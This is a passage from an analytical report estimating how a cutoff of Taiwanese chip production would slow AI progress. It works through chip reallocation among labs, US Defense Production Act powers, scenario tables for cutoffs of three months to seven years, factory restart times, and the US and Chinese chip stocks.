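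Prices like that could draw chips away from other profitable uses. Suppose Meta's recommender systems run on 800,000 H100-equivalents and add $20 billion a year to its advertising revenue. Each H100-equivalent then earns $25,000 a year, so Meta would keep them if it could rent them out for only $15,000 but might give some up for $39,000. But a company running coding agents for banks might outbid a lab that wanted the same chips to train a model it could sell only months later.

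Buying a company brings its chips, contracts and engineers together, which avoids some of the problems with mismatched software. SpaceX acquired xAI and later Cursor, which makes coding tools, and Cursor's staff now develop models with xAI's team. But in the United States, companies must report large mergers to the government and usually wait at least 30 days before completing them. A full antitrust investigation can take most of a year, so a merger would help little in a short cutoff unless regulators sped up their review.

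### What the US government could order

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the US president two powers that could redirect computing capacity. The first is to prioritize orders by rating them. A supplier that is able to fill a rated order must accept it and fill it before its other orders. The second is to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. Before using the act to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that there is no other way to meet defense needs without serious hardship.

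The government could use a rated order to buy months of time on a cloud company's chips, either for its own work or for a lab under a defense contract. The act also protects suppliers from liability for damages when they break other contracts to comply, which would help if an order conflicted with the five-year agreements.

Another part of the act allows companies to cooperate under government supervision with some protection from antitrust law. Labs could use it to share chips or coordinate research without merging. The government set up such an agreement for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

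The act does not give the president a general power to seize data centers. Its original version allowed the government to requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills without authority from Congress. A separate law allows the government to take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill a military order, but it was written for physical goods, and its use for computing services could be challenged in court.

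The military uses rated orders routinely, but their use for AI computing on this scale is untested. Courts have not settled whether the government could require a cloud company to drop thousands of civilian customers so that a private lab could train a model, or how far the protection from damages would reach. In 2023 the Biden administration used the act for AI in a more limited way, requiring companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. That requirement ended when President Trump revoked the underlying order in 2025. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

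A valid order would be most useful for taking over a complete cluster that a lab already knew how to use, because it would not make different chips work together or move a model to new software. The act would apply to few chips outside the United States, though other governments have their own powers. For example, China's 2010 mobilization law allows the state to requisition civilian property in a national defense emergency.

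### One lab's gain and the field's

When one lab takes chips from another, its own progress may speed up, but the field as a whole has no more computing power than before. The table uses the end-2025 estimates and measures each gain in months of fourfold yearly growth:

| Change | Gain for OpenAI | Gain for the five labs together |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI triples its chips by taking them from the other four labs | 9.5 months | None |
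| OpenAI merges with Anthropic | 4.5 months | None |
| OpenAI triples its chips by taking them from outside the five labs | 9.5 months | 4 months |
| All five labs double their chips from outside | 6 months | 6 months |

The estimate in the second row may be slightly too pessimistic for the field as a whole. Competing labs run many of the same experiments in secret, and a merged lab could use some of that computing power for new ones. But fewer independent labs might try fewer approaches. A government that wanted faster progress overall would do better to move chips from advertising to research than from one lab to another.

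For the main calculation, a reasonable middle assumption is that the leading labs together increase their share of the world's chips 1.3-fold in the first year of a cutoff, from 38% to about half. Everyone else would have to give up a fifth of their chips. In the low case, the labs' share stays the same because of contracts and other users' needs. In the high case, it doubles, which would leave less than a quarter of the chips for everyone else and probably require government orders. The calculation applies each increase only once, however long the cutoff lasts, and the labs would still have to divide the extra chips between training and inference.

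## Running the estimate for short and protracted cutoffs

This rough estimate combines all the factors for cutoffs of three months, one year, three years and seven years. In the middle case, today's services could continue through all four cutoffs, and developers could keep training models of today's size. Progress would slow to about 60% of its former pace over a one-year cutoff and to about 25% over a seven-year cutoff.

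### A one-year cutoff worked by hand

Before the cutoff, computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year, and training methods were becoming about six times as efficient each year. Effective compute for training was therefore growing 2.6 × 6 = 15.6-fold a year. If no new chips arrive for a year, 9% of the existing ones fail, and efficiency still rises sixfold, effective compute grows only 0.91 × 6 ≈ 5.5-fold.

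Dividing 5.5 by 15.6 gives 35%, but that is the wrong comparison because growth compounds. The pace of progress is a ratio of logarithms:

**pace = ln(yearly growth during the cutoff) ÷ ln(yearly growth before it)**

Here the ratio is 1.70 ÷ 2.75, or 62%. At 62% of the earlier pace, developers would need about 19 months for progress that used to take 12. Of the 38 percentage points lost, 35 come from new chips that never arrived and 3 from old chips that failed.

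Efficiency might also improve more slowly if experiments stop growing. If its logarithmic growth rate halves, the yearly gain falls from sixfold to √6, or about 2.45-fold. Effective compute then grows 0.91 × 2.45 = 2.2-fold a year, and the pace drops to 29%.

The pace also shows how far behind schedule a cutoff would leave the field:

**delay = length of the cutoff × (1 − pace)**

A year at 62% costs between four and five months of progress, and a year at 29% costs eight and a half.

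### Assumptions for the four lengths

Estimates for the longer cutoffs require assumptions about chip production outside Taiwan in later years. Moving existing chip designs to other factories would take roughly 17 to 28 months, so it could start to help in the second or third year. New factories would take longer; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the typical construction time at three to five years. In the middle case, production outside Taiwan therefore reaches 20% of the normal rate in the third year and averages 40% after that.

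| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable accelerators already outside Taiwan | 2 weeks' worth | 5 weeks' worth | 10 weeks' worth |
| Production outside Taiwan, year 1 | 2% of normal | 5% | 10% |
| Year 2 | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Year 3 | 2% | 20% | 40% |
| Years 4 to 7 | 5% | 40% | 100% |
| Attrition, years 1 to 3 | 9% a year | 4% | 1% |
| Attrition, years 4 to 7 | 15% a year | 8% | 2% |
| Leading labs' share of chips, three-month cutoff | unchanged | unchanged | 1.1 times |
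| Leading labs' share, longer cutoffs | unchanged | 1.3 times | 2 times |

The values for the third year and later are judgments and should be replaced when there is new evidence about factories outside Taiwan. Attrition rises after the third year because every chip from the original stock would then be more than three years old. The labs' share hardly changes in a three-month cutoff because most cloud contracts would still have years left.

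The low and middle cases for efficiency extend the earlier one- and two-year estimates in the same way. The high case keeps the full sixfold and threefold gains for three years, then reduces them to their square roots, about 2.4-fold and 1.7-fold, because there is little reason to expect such fast gains to last seven years on scarce hardware.

The stock at the end of each year is:

**new stock = old stock × (1 − attrition) + new chips**

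A year of deliveries at the normal rate equals about 92% of the starting stock. In the middle case, 96% of the stock remains after each year. Inventories and new production add 13% of the starting stock in the first year, so the stock becomes 0.96 + 0.13 = 1.09 times its starting size. Deliveries are 10% of the normal rate in the second year and 20% in the third, which brings the stock to 1.09 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.92 = 1.14 and then 1.14 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.92 = 1.28.

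This table shows the resulting factors, each relative to the first day. Every cell lists the low, middle and high cases in that order.

| | Three months | One year | Three years | Seven years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working chips | 1.02 / 1.09 / 1.20 | 0.96 / 1.09 / 1.26 | 0.83 / 1.28 / 1.78 | 0.58 / 2.2 / 5.2 |
| Inference efficiency | 1.1 / 1.3 / 1.3 | 1.3 / 2.2 / 3 | 1.8 / 4.7 / 27 | 2.4 / 10 / 243 |
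| Training efficiency | 1.1 / 1.5 / 1.6 | 1.5 / 3.5 / 6 | 3.4 / 13 / 216 | 17 / 46 / 7,776 |
| Labs' share of chips | 1 / 1 / 1.1 | 1 / 1.3 / 2 | 1 / 1.3 / 2 | 1 / 1.3 / 2 |

The estimate assumes that data centers keep their power and that nobody attacks them. It would no longer apply if a war shut down or destroyed a large part of them.

### What the stock could do

| | Three months | One year | Three years | Seven years |
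|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity for today's services (first day = 1) | 1.1 / 1.4 / 1.6 | 1.3 / 2.4 / 3.8 | 1.5 / 6.1 / 48 | 1.4 / 23 / 1,300 |
| Share of the stock needed to develop one large model a year | 0.8% / 0.8% / 0.7% | 0.9% / 0.8% / 0.7% | 1.0% / 0.7% / 0.5% | 1.5% / 0.4% / 0.2% |
| Average pace of progress (former pace = 100%) | 17% / 71% / 105% | 13% / 59% / 99% | 13% / 37% / 81% | 12% / 25% / 59% |
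| Delay by the end, in months | 2 / 1 / 0 | 10 / 5 / 0 | 31 / 23 / 7 | 74 / 63 / 35 |

Service capacity is the number of working chips times inference efficiency, assuming the share of chips serving users stays the same. Even in the low case, it stays above its starting level, but it peaks at about 1.5 times that level and then declines as chips fail faster than software improves. These figures are for today's volume and type of use. If demand kept growing tenfold a year, capacity in the middle case would meet only about a quarter of it after one year.

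The table uses a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, Epoch AI's figure for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, which it lists as the largest known training run. If the final run uses a tenth of the research computing, developing such a model takes about 400,000 H100s for a year. That would be 1.5% of the stock even after seven years of the low case, though a lab would still need enough of those chips in one place.

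The pace of progress varies much more between cases. It combines working chips, the labs' share and training efficiency, and it is averaged over the whole cutoff, so progress in the final year is usually slower than the average. The pace can reach 105% in the short, high case because deliveries from inventories continue almost normally and the labs take over some chips from other users.

The seven-year delays are probably too long, because they are based on the assumption that growth would otherwise have continued at its former pace. Growing 2.6-fold a year for seven years would multiply the world's computing power by 800, to about 38 billion H100-equivalents. Running that much computing power on today's Blackwell chips would take about five times as much electricity as the world generates. Chips will become more efficient, but growth would almost certainly have slowed even without a cutoff,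 so the cutoff would cause only part of the delay.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table shows how much the pace of progress changes, in percentage points, when one assumption moves from its low value to its high value and the others stay at their middle-case values.

| Assumption changed | Three months | One year | Three years | Seven years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency | 50 | 50 | 50 | 32 |
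| Residual supply | 21 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Labs' share of chips | 14 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Attrition | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Training efficiency affects the forecast of progress most, however long the cutoff lasts. Evidence on how research progresses with a constant number of chips would therefore improve the forecast a lot, but more data on chip failures would help little.

In a three-month cutoff, residual supply comes second because accelerators already outside Taiwan could replace weeks of normal deliveries. For semiconductors more generally, World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk* reports that many of the biggest US technology companies have enough to operate for several months.

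After a year, those inventories would be gone, and moving chips to the leading labs would matter more. But moving chips would raise the labs' computing power only once, so its effect on the average pace would shrink as the cutoff went on. By the seventh year, residual supply would matter more again, because the result would depend on how many new factories other countries had built.

Attrition builds up every year but has little effect on the pace, because the lost growth is much larger. At 4% annual attrition, about 1% of the chips have failed after three months, while the lost growth equals 27% of the starting stock. After a year, the figures are 4% and 160%. Attrition matters more for services in a long cutoff. In the seven-year low case, using the middle attrition rates would raise service capacity from 1.4 to about 2 times today's.

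The result also depends on the estimated growth rates before the cutoff. From the lengths of tasks that AI agents can complete, Whitfill and colleagues calculated that training efficiency rises about 3.5-fold a year, with a range of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. Using 3.5 instead of 6 in the hand-worked example lowers the pace from 62% to 52%, because more of the earlier progress would then have come from hardware. The pace similarly falls to 50% if hardware growth is measured by the computation used in the largest training runs, which Epoch AI estimates has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

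### Growth or amount of computing power

A deeper disagreement is whether research speed depends on how fast computing power grows or on how much of it there is. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving the growth of computing power eventually slows progress by 50%. The slowdown is 45% in a version where human researchers also contribute to progress and their number keeps growing 1.6-fold a year.

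By the same arithmetic, if compute stopped growing, progress would slow in the long run to about 10% of its former pace. The length of tasks AI can complete, which had been doubling every seven months, would then take about six years to double. Slowdowns could be worse if additional computing power brings diminishing gains. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this in their forecast of slower compute growth, AI that can do week-long tasks was delayed by seven years instead of two.

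*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how fast a lab should develop AI, with research speed depending on computing power. In its example, quadrupling research compute doubles research speed. If the stock of chips stayed fixed, research would continue at the same speed as on the first day of the cutoff, and the lab would miss only the speed-up that more chips would have brought.

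Suppose that without a cutoff, research compute would quadruple and research speed would double every year. If a cutoff held research speed constant, research would make 69% as much progress over one year, 30% over three years and 4% over seven. These figures leave out the part of the model in which more capable AI speeds up research even with the same chips.

The two approaches also treat reallocation differently. Under the second rule, doubling a lab's research compute would make its research 1.4 times as fast, and it would stay that fast for as long as the lab kept the chips. The main calculation counts the same doubling as a one-time increase in effective compute, so it may understate the benefit of taking chips from other users early in a long cutoff.

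Neither rule is supported by strong evidence for a world in which computing power stops growing. Both give first-year results close to or above the middle case, because progress would not immediately fall to its long-run rate. Their later results differ much more. Under the first rule progress nearly stops, while under the second it continues steadily but falls further and further behind the accelerating progress expected if computing power had kept growing.

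### Restarting after a short cutoff

Chip deliveries would take time to return to normal after a cutoff ended. If the cutoff had stopped only shipping, finished chips would be waiting in Taiwan and could leave at once. But the factories need imported fuel, materials and high-bandwidth memory, so a blockade lasting months could stop production too.

The total loss of production would be:

**weeks of production lost = length of the stop + weeks to requalify + weeks of ruined work**

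Requalifying means checking and adjusting the machines and making test wafers until the factory reliably produces good chips again. Four weeks is a reasonable guess for an undamaged factory, though requalifying many factories after a complete shutdown could take longer. How much work is ruined depends on what happens to the unfinished wafers. At any time, about eight weeks' worth of processors are between fabrication and packaging.

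If all of these survive, a three-month stop means losing 13 + 4 = 17 weeks of production. If all are ruined, the loss is 25 weeks, and the first chips from new wafers ship about 16 weeks after the factories are working properly again. A three-month cutoff could therefore set hardware growth back by nearly six months. Inventories abroad would delay the shortage but do little to reduce the total loss, because sellers would have delivered those chips anyway.

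Zafar's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition* describes a strategy exercise by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, in which TSMC's chip production is disrupted for two months. Under the same assumptions about restarting, a two-month stop would mean losing 13 to 21 weeks of production.

Undamaged factories can restart much faster after a brief interruption. TechInsights' *Taiwan Earthquake and the Semiconductor Industry* describes how TSMC and another Taiwanese chipmaker, UMC, halted work after a magnitude 7.4 earthquake in 2024. TSMC said more than 70% of its tools were running again within 10 hours. Its staff, power and suppliers were still available, which might not be true after a blockade.

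Physical damage would be far worse. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome-inspired missile protection* cites an expert's warning that one well-placed missile could make new iPhones unavailable for three years. That is a guess about one possible attack, but it suggests a war of a few weeks could cause a protracted cutoff.

Even after production recovered, the factories would have trouble making up the lost output. Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* roughly estimates demand for the most advanced wafers at 110 to 120% of available capacity. If TSMC could raise AI chip production 10% above its previous plans, making up 25 weeks of lost production would take 250 weeks, or nearly five years.

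AI companies could get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but not much more packaging, because they already use nearly all of it. Most of the missed chips would therefore never be made up for, and computing power would return to its earlier growth path several months late.

### Published estimates of the delay

Writers on the loss of Taiwan's chips give very different timescales, partly because they measure different things. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites the 20-month estimate for catching up with TSMC. One reader replied that a cited estimate dated from 2022, and thought that factories such as TSMC's in Arizona should now make the slowdown smaller.

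Twenty months is close to the time needed to move an existing chip design to another factory. The first chips could plausibly arrive by then, but matching TSMC's output would take longer. The Arizona factories still depend on packaging in Taiwan, and AI companies need far more chips now than in 2022.

If no chips arrived for 20 months and supply then returned to normal, AI would advance at about 38% of its normal pace during the cutoff, assuming the middle efficiency estimate and 4% attrition. By the end of the cutoff, the field would be about a year behind schedule rather than 20 months, because better methods would continue to make up part of the loss.

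The post's much more pessimistic prediction, of 15 years at early-2000s production levels, comes from a 2022 discussion. The participants assume that Taiwan's whole chip industry is destroyed, estimate that replacing it would cost trillions of dollars, and argue that experienced engineers would be harder to replace than buildings. One thought that new factories elsewhere would take at least a few years to build and that the world might end up a decade or more behind.

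That prediction covers all chips, including those in cars and phones. AI accelerators use only part of the most advanced production, and their buyers can pay more than most. A long collapse in overall chip production could therefore be less severe for AI, if companies also rebuilt packaging capacity.

If production outside Taiwan stayed at 2% of normal for 15 years and the other low assumptions continued, today's services would fall below their original volume during the tenth year. After 15 years, capacity would be about 70% of its starting level. This is one of the few combinations of assumptions in which the existing chips could no longer support present services.

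Other forecasters, who put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%, counted an invasion of Taiwan among the events that could derail it. They expected the loss of TSMC to delay it by a handful of years. A critic objected that Samsung was only about one generation behind TSMC and that Nvidia had recently used Samsung to make its most advanced GPUs.

The forecasters replied that Nvidia would first have to buy capacity from Samsung, which would have to get out of existing contracts. Companies would then still have to transfer the designs and build enough new factories. This answers the objection fairly well, since having similar technology doesn't mean having spare capacity. The critic also leaves out packaging.

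However, part of the forecasters' argument is out of date. They doubted that Nvidia could outbid Apple, which earned about $10 billion in profit a month. Nvidia's gross profit averaged about $29 billion a month in the quarter to October 2026, so it could now compete for almost any available capacity.

A handful of years is a reasonable estimate of the delay from a protracted cutoff. In the middle case, the delay is nearly two years after three years of cutoff and about five years after seven. The forecasters suggested that a delay of a few years might have an even chance of pushing an achievement past 2043 if it would otherwise have come in the 5 or 10 years before then.

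The rough forum model based on AI 2027 estimates how an invasion would affect each country's leading lab. In the model, the American lab's supply of new chips falls to between one-eighteenth and one-twelfth of its previous level, close to the middle estimate for production outside Taiwan. The American labs also merge, which gives the leading one 2.5 times as much computing power. In one version, the speed of research is proportional to the square root of computing power, so the merger makes the lab's research about 1.6 times as fast.

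The size of that merger is plausible, since the five leading American labs together had about 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025. But the model describes what happens to one lab, and a merger adds no chips to the field as a whole.

The model's assumptions about production are harder to accept. After the invasion, the American lab's supply of new chips still grows about 3.4-fold a year, so even after a cut to one-eighteenth, it returns to its earlier level within two and a half years. The Chinese lab's computing power continues to grow fivefold a year, even though the model assumes that both countries can use only domestic chips. This unequal treatment accounts for much of the finding that China could catch up.

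None of these estimates fully accounts for how a war would affect the economy. Insurance Journal (2026) published estimates that US output would fall by 6.6% in the first year and China's by 11%. A 2022 report for the US semiconductor industry, described by World Trade Scanner, estimated that losing Taiwanese chips would reduce output by 11% in the US and 16% in China. A recession would reduce demand for AI services, so existing chips could meet it more easily, but it could also leave labs with less money for research.

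Insurance Journal estimates a 23% fall for South Korea. South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, so a loss of that size would make the high estimates of residual supply hard to believe.

### American and Chinese stocks if production stopped

If every chip factory in the world stopped, the United States would still have a much larger stock of AI chips than China. Based on shares estimated from customs records, it would have about 34 million H100-equivalents in December 2026, and China would have roughly 5 million. If chips failed at the same rate in both countries, the ratio of about seven to one would stay the same however long the cutoff lasted.

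One American company, Google, has more AI computing power than all of China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google held around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total at the time. China's large data centers also have less computing power than their American counterparts. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

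China's stock could still grow before a cutoff. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that a new export rule could allow sales of up to one million chips. If these were all Nvidia H200s, they would raise China's total by about a fifth. A war would probably end the smuggling and many of the rentals abroad.

The LessWrong post on Taiwan considers a war in which China disables American chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks, and the United States retaliates against Chinese ones. It suggests that America's larger existing stock of chips might then give it an advantage. According to the post, this advantage is less certain if only Taiwan's production stops, because China's factories would probably keep running.

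But their output is small. At about 2% of normal world deliveries, Chinese production would add roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents a year, or 18% of China's current stock. If no chips failed and the United States added none, China would need more than 30 years to catch up at that rate, or about five if its production doubled every year.

Doubling every year would be difficult. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks this could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also cites export controls on chipmaking equipment and unreliable software for Chinese chips. But Nvidia's output would collapse in a cutoff, so China could gain ground even while producing few chips.
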